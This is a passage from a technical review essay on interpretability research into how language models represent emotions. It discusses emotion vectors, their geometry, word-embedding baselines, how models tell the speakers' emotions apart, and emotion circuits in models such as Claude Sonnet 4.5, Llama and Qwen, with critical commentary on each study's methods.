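But the method was not the same. Jeong subtracted the average activation on neutral text, whereas Sofroniew's team subtracted the average over all emotions. If $\bar h$ is the average over emotions and $\bar h_0$ the average on neutral text, then

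$$\bar h_e - \bar h_0 = (\bar h_e - \bar h) + (\bar h - \bar h_0).$$

The last term, the difference between emotional and neutral text, is the same for every emotion, so it makes all of Jeong's vectors point in more similar directions. Suppose that happy text averages $(1,2)$, sad text $(-1,2)$ and neutral text $(0,0)$. Subtracting the neutral average leaves happy and sad vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, $(0,2)$, instead leaves $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with a cosine similarity of −1.

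The choice of baseline affects Anthropic's result as well. Vectors made by subtracting their own average must sum to zero. If $n$ such vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine similarity is always

$$-\frac{1}{n-1},$$

so some pairs have to be negative whatever the model represents. With only two emotions the answer would be −1 for any pair, including happy and joyful. For 20 emotions of equal length the average would be −0.05, while the averages that Jeong reports run from 0.36 to 0.67. The negative cosine between joy and sadness in Claude is therefore informative only because joy and excitement, say, do not have one too. Jeong could check the disagreement by recentring the existing vectors, and I would expect most of it to disappear.

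The studies also differ in the shapes they report. Sun and colleagues report that their vectors form a circle on the valence and arousal axes. The circle is rough even in the Llama layer where it is tightest, with the standard deviation of the distances from the centre about a quarter of the average distance. Because the team fitted the axes so closely to the ratings of the 27 words, the plot may mostly reproduce those ratings.

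Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that models' representations of emotions form a V. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart from a model's activations on Reddit comments, and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. On the resulting map of emotions, neutral text sits at the point of the V, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Human ratings often have this shape, since very pleasant and very unpleasant things both tend to be intense. The map matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

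The difference arises partly because Choi and Weber plotted neutral text as a point on their map, whereas Sun and colleagues subtracted it before plotting. Choi and Weber also used only the comments that each model had classified correctly (19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral), so their map leaves out most of the harder cases.

They also find that the differences between emotions are spread over many dimensions, about 17 in Gemma for 20 emotions. This seems to contradict the two dominant axes, but their measure of distance may exaggerate the number of dimensions. Because Gemma's classifiers averaged above 90% accuracy, the measure places all the emotions nearly equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points spread evenly over 19 dimensions whatever they represent.

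There is other evidence that two axes leave out useful information. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained a language model's embeddings to lie on a circle. The circular embeddings were easier to interpret and performed better when compressed to few dimensions, but they were worse at distinguishing fine-grained emotions. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and intense, but a reply that confuses them will give little comfort.

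### How sentiment changes with use

Even the contrast between positive and negative varies slightly with usage, meaning a text's tone and audience. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* tests this with 221 invented events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). Subtracting the negative version's activation from the positive version's gives a difference vector for each event and usage.

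Averaged over events, these differences point in almost the same direction for every usage. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average differences for tone and for audience had median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98 with a shared sentiment direction. But for a single pair of texts, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Removing it therefore left 83% to 91% of the length, because removing a share $s$ of the squared length leaves $\sqrt{1-s}$ of the length.

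Much of this remainder must come from each event's details and wording, which cancel out in the averages, but some of it follows usage. The researchers used activations at the last token to match the remainders for unseen events to the closest usage average. Their accuracy was 28 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels. When they steered Llama with the part related to tone, the steered text was judged closer to the target tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment.

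An emotion vector computed from short stories captures what those stories share. A sadness vector computed this way could miss some of what matters in a formal letter of condolence or an explanation of death to a child.

### The word-embedding objection

This geometry might come from the words alone. Before the first layer runs, a transformer looks up a fixed list of numbers, called a static embedding, for each token. The embedding for "tears" is the same whether the text is about grief or onions. Since words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, "afraid" and "scared" may end up close together without the model inferring what anyone feels.

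Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the 171 emotion words, might give a similar structure, and they call the geometry a "sanity check". Banning the emotion's name from the stories doesn't rule this out, because the stories still describe frightened characters trembling and grieving ones weeping.

Hollowell tested the objection by averaging the static embeddings of the tokens in each story and applying the rest of the recipe unchanged. This baseline ignores word order and uses none of Gemma's layers, yet it reproduced much of the geometry found at layer 31, where Hollowell did the main analysis. The cosine similarity between "afraid" and "scared" was 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. The first component covered 23% of the variance, compared with 27%, and its correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.72.

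Arousal was the exception, at 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 at layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it. That may be too strong, because both figures concern only the second component. Arousal in the embeddings could be spread over other components, as it is in the vectors that Sun and colleagues studied. Fitting arousal to several components of the embeddings would test this.

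Another of Hollowell's results looks like strong evidence for the geometry but is weaker than it seems. On 723 natural documents, vectors with a high cosine similarity also tended to have high readings on the same tokens, and the two measures agreed at $r = 0.91$ across all pairs of emotions. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the correlation between their readings is

$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}},$$

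where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary. If they varied equally in all directions, this would equal the cosine similarity exactly, even on text with no emotion in it. Real activations don't vary equally, so the result is not automatic, but some agreement is.

Checking the geometry of emotion vectors is still useful because bad vectors would probably fail. If the vector for "joyful" had been closer to "terrified" than to "happy", the method used to produce the vectors would be faulty. Passing is much weaker evidence that the vectors are good, since averaged embeddings nearly pass too.

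Better evidence comes from texts that use almost the same words but differ in what they imply. Sofroniew's team wrote a message from a user who feels great, has just taken Tylenol for pain and wants help getting more. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, although the message was just as cheerful. Changing one digit would hardly affect an average of static embeddings, and the rise depends on information about what that much Tylenol does.

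The reverse test, in *Whether, Not Which* (2026), compares texts full of emotional keywords with clinical descriptions that convey the same emotions without them. In the instruction-tuned Llama-8B, texts about the same emotion had an average similarity of 0.89 across the two styles, compared with 0.78 for texts about different emotions. In the other three models for which the paper gives figures, the gap was about 0.01 or less, although probes could still detect emotion from the activations. Four texts per category are too few to show whether those models organise emotion by its wording.

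Neither test shows that a model uses these representations when it writes, which has to be tested with steering and ablation. Steering with vectors built from static embeddings would be a useful control. If they worked as well as the emotion vectors, averaging over 205,200 stories would have added little beyond what the vocabulary already provides.

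## How a model separates the user's emotion from its reply

A frightened user usually needs a steady reply. To write one, a model has to recognize that the user is afraid and then produce text with a different emotional tone. A high reading on the fear vector could reflect fear in the user, in the reply, or in someone the user is writing about.

### Inferring an emotion from a situation

Many psychologists hold that people's emotions follow from how they judge a situation, such as whether it is pleasant, who is responsible for it, and whether they could have controlled it. They call these judgments *appraisals*. A person who loses a job may feel sad if the cause was a recession, guilty if it was their own mistake, or angry if it was a colleague's lie.

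In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for appraisals inside a language model. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had named the emotion they felt and rated the event from 1 to 5 on a series of appraisals. One writer, who had baked a strawberry cobbler, reported pride and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other people's responsibility. Another, whose housemate had come at them with a knife, reported fear and gave the opposite ratings.

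Ten open models chose the writer's emotion from a list of 13. They were right at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. The analysis covered only the events that a model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 for each model, so the findings describe only successful inference.

They studied the appraisals in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. For each appraisal $a$ they trained a probe to predict the writer's rating from the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt:

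$$\hat r_a = v_a \cdot h + b_a.$$

The vector $v_a$ then serves as a direction for that appraisal. The probes' predictions on new events improved until about layer 10 of 16, then levelled off.

Steering with $v_a$ directly would be hard to interpret because appraisals overlap. Pleasant events, for instance, may also tend to be predictable. The researchers therefore removed from each direction the part that the other appraisal directions could account for. If the pleasantness direction were $(2,1)$ and the only other direction were $(0,1)$, they would steer with $(2,0)$.

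Adding these cleaned directions at layer 9 changed the model's answers much as appraisal theory predicts. Attributing more responsibility to other people made anger a more common answer, and attributing less made guilt more common. Raising pleasantness favoured joy and pride, while lowering it favoured sadness, guilt and anger. When the researchers made events both more pleasant and less attributable to others, pride became more common and joy disappeared. When they made events less pleasant and less attributable to others, guilt and fear increased and anger disappeared.

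The results don't establish that the model derives emotions from appraisals. The model had to name an emotion, and the probes read the token just before its answer, when the activation may already contain the chosen label. A probe could then predict from the label "anger" alone that the writer blamed someone else. The direction for other people's responsibility might be little more than the anger direction minus the guilt direction, and adding it would change the label without involving any judgment about responsibility. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals might only correlate with the emotions, or follow from them. A stricter test would hold the emotion constant and check whether the probe can identify which angry writers blamed others most.

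### Knowing an emotion and reasoning about it

Events in which one person feels a single emotion are also fairly easy for models. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) compares how well models represent emotions with how well they reason about them in harder scenarios.

The representations did well. The researchers computed emotion directions from scenarios written by a language model and tested them on other kinds of text. Each test used a pair of texts, only one of which expressed the target emotion, and the direction had to give that text the higher reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, the anger direction was right for 91% of pairs of personal anecdotes, the same as a direction computed from anecdotes. For happiness the figures were 97% and 96%. Tweets were harder, at 86% for anger and about 76% for happiness. (All these figures come from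 whichever layer did best, which flatters them a little.)

For reasoning, the researchers took questions from EmoBench, the test of emotional understanding that Soligo and colleagues used to check Gemma. Each question describes a scenario, names a person in it and offers six possible emotions, so guessing would score about 17%. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Some prompts also included a hint, which was either the cause of the person's emotion or the emotion itself.

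| Model | No hint: direct / reasoned | Cause given: direct / reasoned | Emotion given: direct / reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.5% / 16.5% | 16% / 21% | 27% / 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% / 42.5% | 33% / 62% | 81.5% / 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% / 22% | 39.5% / 35% | 73% / 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% / 45.5% | 58.5% / 59% | 82% / 74% |

Without a hint, every model got fewer than half the questions right, and only Llama-3.1-8B gained much from reasoning. Reasoning also made Llama more certain of both its right and wrong answers. On questions it got wrong, its average uncertainty was 1.56 bits when it answered directly and 0.26 bits after reasoning. An even spread over the six options would be 2.58 bits.

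The hints help to show where the models went wrong. Telling Llama-3.1-8B the cause raised its score after reasoning from 42.5% to 62%, so it often must have missed what the person was reacting to. But Gemma-2-9B chose the wrong option 18% of the time even when the prompt contained the right answer, and 26% of the time if it reasoned first. Those mistakes can hardly come from poor emotional understanding. They look more like trouble using information in the prompt, and they suggest that the unhinted scores understate what the models know about emotions. (The smallest model also failed to give a usable option number a fifth of the time after reasoning.)

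Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that representing emotions does not make a model equally good at reasoning about them. That seems right for these models, but none has more than about 9 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

### The end of the message and the start of the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets from the user's emotion to the emotion of its reply. They wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user's boss has just fired them after fifteen years. In another, the user complains that Claude's last response was useless. Each message ends by asking what Claude thinks.

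The team took emotion readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon just before the reply. The two sets of readings correlated at only $r = 0.11$, which suggests that the model does not simply carry the user's emotion forward.

They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon predicted these averages better than readings at the user's full stop did ($r = 0.87$ against $0.59$). The emotional tone of the reply is therefore largely readable before Claude starts writing it.

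The three correlations fit together almost too tightly. If the user's readings correlate with the colon's at 0.11, and the colon's with the reply's at 0.87, the highest possible correlation between the user's and the reply's is

$$0.11 \times 0.87 + \sqrt{(1-0.11^2)(1-0.87^2)} \approx 0.586.$$

The reported figure of 0.59 is possible only because of rounding. If the figures are right, the reply's readings are an almost perfect weighted sum of the other two, which is unlikely for real data. Perhaps the team computed the 0.11 from a different selection of readings. The contrast between 0.87 and 0.59 doesn't depend on the 0.11, but eight messages are too few for precise estimates.

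The reading for "loving" rose between the user's message and the colon in all eight cases. The team takes this as a sign that Claude prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses. But two of the eight users didn't need much care. One had only learned that honey never spoils, and the other had to write a boring sales report. So the rise may reflect the assistant's usual friendliness more than a response to distress.

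In a longer transcript, some of the user's emotion carried over into Claude's reply, and Claude added some composure. The user wrote an excited message full of exclamation marks about talking to an AI, and Claude answered warmly. The "happy" vector was active in both the message and the reply. The "calm" vector was essentially inactive in the user's message and became active at the colon before the reply and in the reply itself.

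The hardest of the eight messages comes from a user who has had sharp chest pains for a few weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. A reply that matched the user's mood would be reassuring but could be dangerous, so a caring reply should show more concern than the user does. Claude's reply thanked the user for sharing this and warned that pains lasting for weeks need proper attention.

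In this case, the readings on the user's text could reflect either the user's confidence or the danger the user is ignoring. The messages about Tylenol suggest that they can reflect the danger, because the "terrified" reading was already higher for the larger dose while Claude was still processing the user's cheerful words. The user expressed no terror, so Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as an assessment of the situation.

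A reading taken on a user's message may therefore mix what the user feels with what the circumstances warrant. The correlation of 0.11 shows that the emotional content changes before the reply begins, but not that the earlier readings measure the user's own feelings.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

To separate the user's emotion from the AI's, the team needed text in which the two varied independently. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. They then computed four sets of emotion vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion they sorted the dialogues by and whose words they took the activations from.

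| Whose emotion | On the user's words | On the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The present-speaker vector for an emotion pointed in much the same direction whether the user or the assistant was speaking. The two kinds of other-speaker vector also resembled each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular.

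This arrangement lets one activation represent both speakers' emotions separately. Suppose sadness in the present speaker lies along $(1,0)$ and sadness in the other speaker along $(0,1)$. While the model writes a composed reply to a grieving user, the activation might be $(0.1, 0.9)$. Projecting it onto the two directions gives 0.1 for the assistant's sadness and 0.9 for the user's, and changing either number does not affect the other. If both kinds of sadness shared a direction, the model would have only one number for both speakers.

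The emotion vectors computed from stories resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones. When the story-based vector for "sad" gives a low reading during a reply, the model may therefore still represent the user's sadness along the other-speaker direction, which the story-based vector mostly misses.

The model uses the same directions whoever is speaking, much as "I" and "you" refer to different people with each turn in a conversation. This is evidence against a special store for the assistant's emotions, which should have made the vectors for the assistant's emotion differ from those for the user's. When the team replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", the resulting vectors were very similar to the originals. Since neither speaker now had the assistant's label, the model must have a general way of representing the emotions of people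 in dialogue, which it probably learned in pretraining.

The team can't rule out a special store that its method missed. The AI in these dialogues was a character with an assigned mood, such as melancholy or excitement, and Claude may represent such a character differently from how it represents itself in an ordinary conversation. Dialogues that Claude produced in its usual role would be a better place to look, though researchers could not randomly assign emotions to them.

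The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain part of the response. When the team greeted Claude with "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with the present-speaker vector for "afraid", Claude wrote that it did not know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user "You're safe". The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology, and the one for "nervous" produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." The one for "surprised" worked less well, making Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

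The geometry of the vectors supports the same conclusion. The present speaker's emotion vectors closest to the other speaker's anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. For the other speaker's fear, the closest was "valiant", but "paranoid" and "afraid" were also near, which would fit fear spreading from one speaker to the other. For the other speaker's nervousness, the closest were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". These resemble human reactions to other people's emotions, though not all are kind.

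Across all the emotions, intense ones in one speaker tended to go with quieter ones in the other ($r = -0.47$), while the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.07$). The team suggests that the model may regulate the intensity of a conversation. But the dialogues might produce the same pattern. The model that wrote them may have followed its instructions more closely when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair. The vectors would then capture the likely reaction along with the other person's emotion.

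If this mixture is real, Claude does not represent the two usual parts of empathy, understanding and responding, as separate directions. The direction for another person's fear would also represent some of the reassurance.

### Local emotion and lasting states

The emotion vectors mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, so the reading for sadness can disappear when the conversation turns to a recipe. By contrast, a person who hears bad news in the morning is usually still sad in the afternoon, even while discussing something else.

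Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a separate signal that would persist. They generated dialogues that began by describing a character's emotional state, and varied how that state related to what the character said. They then trained a probe on the activations from the character's words to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, a task where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

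| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story | 0.76 |
| Discusses other people | 0.83 |

The probe beats chance even when the character never shows the emotion, which suggests a lasting state, but the team concludes that it may have learned peculiarities of its training dialogues instead. When a character is secretly angry, for instance, the model may write that character's lines in a slightly different style, and the probe could pick up on the style. On a large collection of natural documents, the probe's readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. Accuracy was also lowest for the neutral topic, where a persistent signal would be easiest to tell apart from an emotion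 in the text.

The team also computed vectors from dialogues in which a character hid an emotion. In one, a character called Cameron desperately needed a promotion, did not get it, and discussed the news calmly with a colleague. The team calls the results "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent the act of concealing or denying an emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself. In natural text, the vector for hidden anger responded to people saying that they were not angry. Steering with the vector for hidden fear made a threatened man deny that he was afraid.

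When users criticised Claude, it answered calmly, and the vector for deflected anger became more active while the vector for ordinary anger did not. The deflected-anger vector did not become more active when users described an injustice to somebody else. Claude may have been hiding its anger, but the vector could equally represent a familiar kind of exchange, in which one person is rude and the other stays polite. The deflection vectors also responded to some very positive prompts, which the team can't explain.

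The failure to find a lasting state may have to do with how transformers work. A transformer doesn't need to carry information forward through every token, because attention can fetch it from earlier ones. In simplified form, what one attention unit adds at token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W h_s,$$

where $h_s$ is the activation at an earlier token, $W$ is a matrix fixed by training, and the weights $a_{t,s}$ add up to 1. Each weight depends on how well the current token matches a "key" computed from the earlier one. The list $W h_s$ is called its "value".

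Suppose a user mentions that their dog has died, then spends ten messages on a recipe. The activations during the recipe might contain no trace of grief. If the user then writes that they keep filling the dog's bowl, attention can give a large weight to the earlier message and retrieve its information through the stored keys and values. The grief would influence the reply without having been present at every token in between. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a character's lasting emotional state, if there is one, might exist only in these keys and values. That state might also be present throughout in a form that a linear probe can't read.

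One of their experiments fits the idea of retrieval. They wrote 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. When the text returned to a friend who had been calm, even with just the word "her", the reading for "calm" rose again and the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model evidently retrieves each person's emotion when that person becomes relevant.

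It is less clear whether attention retrieves an emotion the model inferred earlier or only the facts, from which the model infers the emotion again. In the example of the dog, the model might retrieve the user's grief, or it might retrieve the death and infer the grief again. Researchers could test this by removing the sadness direction from the earlier message's activations while leaving the rest intact. If the sadness reading still recovered when the user mentioned the bowl, the model would probably be inferring the emotion again.

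The answer would also matter for the team's proposal to use emotion readings as a live monitor. A monitor that used only the latest tokens could miss a user's grief while the conversation stayed on the recipe.

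## Which parts of the network carry emotion

A model that connects a mention of the dog's bowl to the user's grief must infer the grief in some layers and retrieve it in others. Researchers often give different answers about where each step happens, partly because "where" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of location

Researchers can locate an emotion by finding where a probe can read it, where changing the activations changes the output, or which components compute it. Suppose a model with 32 layers processes the words "my dog died". In layer 5, one component adds sadness to the activation at "died". In layer 8, attention copies the sadness to the colon before the reply. The later layers use the copy to produce the reply, and the original remains at "died".

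Each layer adds to the residual stream, so layer 5's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at "died" can therefore read the sadness at any layer from 5 to 32. Removing the sadness at "died" changes the reply only if it is removed before layer 8 copies it. Only layer 5 computes the sadness. Researchers could therefore correctly locate it in layers 5 to 32, layers 5 to 8, or layer 5 alone, depending on whether they tested where it can be read, where removing it changes the reply, or where it is computed.

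Reading and intervening also gave different results when Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between activities. The "blissful" and "hostile" readings on an activity's description predicted how strongly Claude preferred it about equally well at every depth tested, but adding those vectors to the activations on the description strongly affected Claude's choices only in the middle layers.

The team suggests that attention in the middle layers may extract the emotion from the description and use it to choose an activity. That would explain why steering in later layers does little, but not why steering in early layers does little too. Perhaps the layers that follow the early ones recompute the emotion from the words and override the change.

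### From the connotation of words to their meaning in context

In three of its tests, Anthropic tracked the emotion readings through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each test compared prompts that were identical except for a word or a digit.

One test used two versions of a prompt from a user who has been married for ten years. Things have lately been "really good" in one version and "really hard" in the other, and both then describe, in the same words, a big anniversary party with close friends and live music. At "good" or "hard", the "happy" readings for the two versions differed most in the early layers. During the party description, the difference almost disappeared in the early layers but remained in the late layers. The late-layer difference peaked at "throwing" (as in throwing a party), then stayed small until the colon before the reply, where it was large again. The late layers thus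 reflect the state of the marriage, which affects how the model should reply.

The Tylenol messages first differ at the digit "1" or "8". Neither digit has much emotional connotation, and the early layers showed no systematic difference between them. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap was largest at the colon. That makes sense, because the model can't recognise an overdose until it reaches the word "Tylenol", which comes after the digit.

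The last test compared a user who was "feeling" an emotion with one who was "not feeling" it. At the word for the emotion, the early layers produced similar readings for both users. In the late layers, the reading fell almost to zero for the user who denied the emotion but stayed high for the user who expressed it. At the word "now", which ends the user's statement, even the early layers distinguished the two users, so those layers must take some account of context. At the colon, the distinction appeared only in later layers.

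Sofroniew's team concludes that early layers represent the emotional connotation of words, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. They also found that the differences between the base and finished versions of Claude, measured at the colon, were larger in later layers, as expected if those layers prepare the tone of the reply.

However, the difference was bound to grow somewhat with depth if the context had any effect at all. The two party descriptions use the same tokens, so their activations start out identical and can differ only after attention has brought in information from "good" or "hard". It is more informative that the difference lasts into the late layers and has the right emotional sign. The marriage and Tylenol traces each come from a single pair of prompts, so they illustrate the pattern without showing how general it is.

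### Finding the components

These readings show where emotion can be decoded, but not which components put it there. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for those components, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers.

A transformer layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, contains several *heads*, each of which fetches information from earlier tokens in its own way. The second, the MLP, processes each token separately. It computes a long list of numbers, called *neurons*, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream.

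The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios without explicit emotion words, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. To vary the emotion while keeping the event the same, they had Llama reply to each of the 480 events six times, once for each emotion, under an instruction such as "Always reply in anger." They recorded the activations after every sublayer at the last token of each prompt. For each event, they subtracted the average activation across the six emotions from the activation for each emotion. They then averaged these differences over all events to get a direction for each emotion at each sublayer.

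A linear probe could separate the six emotions perfectly in the first layer, but it may only have detected the emotion's name, which appears in the instruction and which the first attention sublayer can copy to the last token. Clusters in the activations became visible from layer 9. By layer 12, anger was close to disgust, and sadness was close to fear.

To find the neurons that push towards an emotion, the researchers multiplied each neuron's value $g_j$ by the overlap between the vector it adds, $w_j$, and the emotion direction $v_e$:

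$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e).$$

Suppose anger lies along $(1,0)$ and two neurons both have the value 3. Each neuron adds its value times a fixed vector, which is $(0.5, 2)$ for the first and $(0, 2)$ for the second. The first neuron therefore contributes 1.5 to anger and the second contributes nothing, although both are equally active.

This shortcut isn't available for attention heads, so the team set each head's output to zero in turn, recomputed the residual stream, and measured how far its projection onto the emotion direction fell. The heads that caused the largest drops ranked highest.

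They then checked the rankings on 480 new events. Setting the top two or four neurons in each layer to zero sharply reduced the emotion's projection, summed over layers, and zeroing up to 128 reduced it only slightly more. A few heads per layer likewise accounted for most of the effect of removing heads. Removing random neurons or heads made almost no difference, averaged over ten selections. The researchers also removed the emotion instruction and raised the top components towards the values typical of the emotion. A small number of these components produced most of the increase in the projection.

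Wang and colleagues conclude that these components are necessary and sufficient for emotional expression, but the experiments up to this point measure only the projection onto the emotion direction. They selected neurons that push activations along that direction, so removing those neurons was likely to lower the projection, though they could not have assumed how few it would take. They don't report whether removing the neurons also makes the model's replies less emotional, as it should if the neurons are necessary for emotional expression.

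### Assembling the circuits

The team then combined the neurons and heads into one *circuit* for each emotion. To decide how many components to take from each sublayer, they added a small amount of the emotion direction at one sublayer at a time and measured how far this moved the activation after the final layer. They compared the movement with a fixed reference, the average emotion direction from layers 21 to 25, where the directions hardly change from one sublayer to the next.

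The researchers gave each circuit 560 components, an average of ten for each of the 56 sublayers. They assigned every sublayer a minimum share, divided the rest in proportion to each sublayer's influence, and selected the highest-ranked neurons and heads. Because the researchers chose the circuits' size and made them span all the layers, neither property is evidence of how widely emotion processing is distributed in Llama.

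The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). The team takes this to mean that neurons are specific to an emotion while heads carry emotional context in general. But some of the difference must come from a layer having far fewer heads than neurons, since two circuits made of randomly chosen components would also overlap more in their heads.

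To control the model, the researchers removed the emotion instruction and added to each component the average difference they had recorded for the target emotion. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched that emotion. The baselines were the original instruction and ordinary steering, which added the emotion direction in layers 11 to 20. The team repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, doubling the additions to the circuit.

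| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Steering | 91.2% | 32.5% |
| Modulating the circuit | 99.7% | 66.2% |

In Llama, the circuit's advantage over prompting is tiny. Out of 2,880 replies, 10 failed with the circuit and 30 with the prompt. Its advantage over steering is larger but comes mostly from one emotion. Of the 253 failures with steering, 155 were for surprise, which the circuit produced every time. The paper gives results for only one steering strength and one range of layers, so better-tuned steering might close some of the gap.

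The circuit results are still striking because the instruction had been removed. The added differences came from runs in which the model was following the instruction, so the experiment essentially reproduces part of what the prompt does to the activations. Doing this in 560 neurons and heads is enough to produce the emotion, which is good evidence that they are sufficient in this model for two-sentence replies in six emotions.

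The Qwen results are much weaker. The circuit beat steering overall, but it produced anger only 18% of the time and fear 41%. Its success also depended on the event's outcome. Sadness appeared in 96% of replies to bad outcomes but only 32% of replies to good ones, while happiness fell from 100% after good outcomes to 60% after bad ones. These differences are hard to reconcile with the claim that the mechanism works regardless of context.

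Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer towards negative emotions. But the model wrote angry replies 96% of the time when prompted to, so any such effect would have to be specific to steering rather than to anger itself. Perhaps the method is less suited to Qwen because it was developed on Llama.

The controls for Qwen's heads also failed in part. Removing one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129 on average. Removing the top-ranked head instead lowered it by less than that for every emotion except surprise. Removing the chosen heads was consistently more damaging than removing random ones only when the researchers removed four or more. Qwen's neurons passed this control easily, but their effect did not plateau as it did in Llama. The top neurons matter far more individually, but a great many others contribute. For anger, removing the top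 two neurons per layer lowered the score by 100, and removing 512 lowered it by 837.

### Emotion in most neurons

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found emotion almost everywhere they looked, which seems to contradict the idea of a compact circuit. They relate their result to an old dispute in neuroscience between localist theories, which assign each emotion to particular brain regions, and constructionist theories, which hold that emotions arise from general-purpose processes spread across the brain. They see language models as closer to the constructionist picture.

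Researchers tested each neuron in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as an emotion detector. They took the neuron's highest value anywhere in a text and measured how well that value separated texts with one emotion from all the others. They counted a neuron as selective if its area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.9, where 0.5 is chance.

On average, 75% of the neurons in a layer passed the test for the six basic emotions. The share was 98% for sadness, 97% for surprise and 48% for fear. It varied little with depth, from about 76% in the first and last layers to a peak of 79% in layer 26.

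These percentages are so high that they may partly reflect something simpler than emotion, such as text length. A longer text gives every neuron more chances to reach a high value, so if sad texts in the sample tended to be longer, almost any neuron would seem to detect sadness. The high figure for the first layer also suggests that much of the effect comes from wording, because by that point the network has done little to combine words into a situation.

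Evidence independent of this neuron test suggests that emotion directions are consistent across datasets. Reichman and colleagues computed emotion directions from neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten in different emotions. They compared these with directions from eight sets of human writing in English and five other languages. The sets included Reddit comments, Hindi short stories, and eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays. Across the models they tested, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, and it was about as high for other languages as for English. The order of the emotions along the main axes also stayed similar from layer to layer.

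Individual texts are hard to classify even though the average directions agree. Probes in the space derived from the rewritten sentences identified the emotion in human texts only 39% to 47% of the time, which was still above chance. The shared structure is mainly one of direction, since the distances between emotions varied. In the post-trained version of OLMo 2, about half the layers distorted these distances severely.

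### Whether the two findings conflict

Reichman's team counted neurons that respond to emotion, and Wang's team looked for neurons that add to it. These depend on different weights. Roughly speaking, a neuron's value depends on the overlap between its input weights $u_j$ and the activation. If the activation contains an amount $a$ of an emotion, so that $h = h_0 + a v_e$, then

$$u_j \cdot h = u_j \cdot h_0 + a\,(u_j \cdot v_e).$$

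This changes with $a$ for nearly every neuron, because very few have input weights exactly perpendicular to the emotion direction. Whether a neuron strengthens the emotion depends instead on $w_j \cdot v_e$, the overlap of its output with that direction. A few neurons could therefore write an emotion into the residual stream while thousands of others respond to it.

The tasks also differed. Reichman studied neurons while the model processed emotional text, whereas Wang studied them while the model prepared a reply in an emotion named in the prompt. So the finding that a small set of components can produce an emotion is compatible with the finding that researchers can read it from a large set.

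If emotion is redundant, a model should still handle it without any particular few components, so it would be a conflict if the small set were also necessary. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which masking "emotion neurons" produced inconsistent or trivial changes, which they interpret as redundancy.

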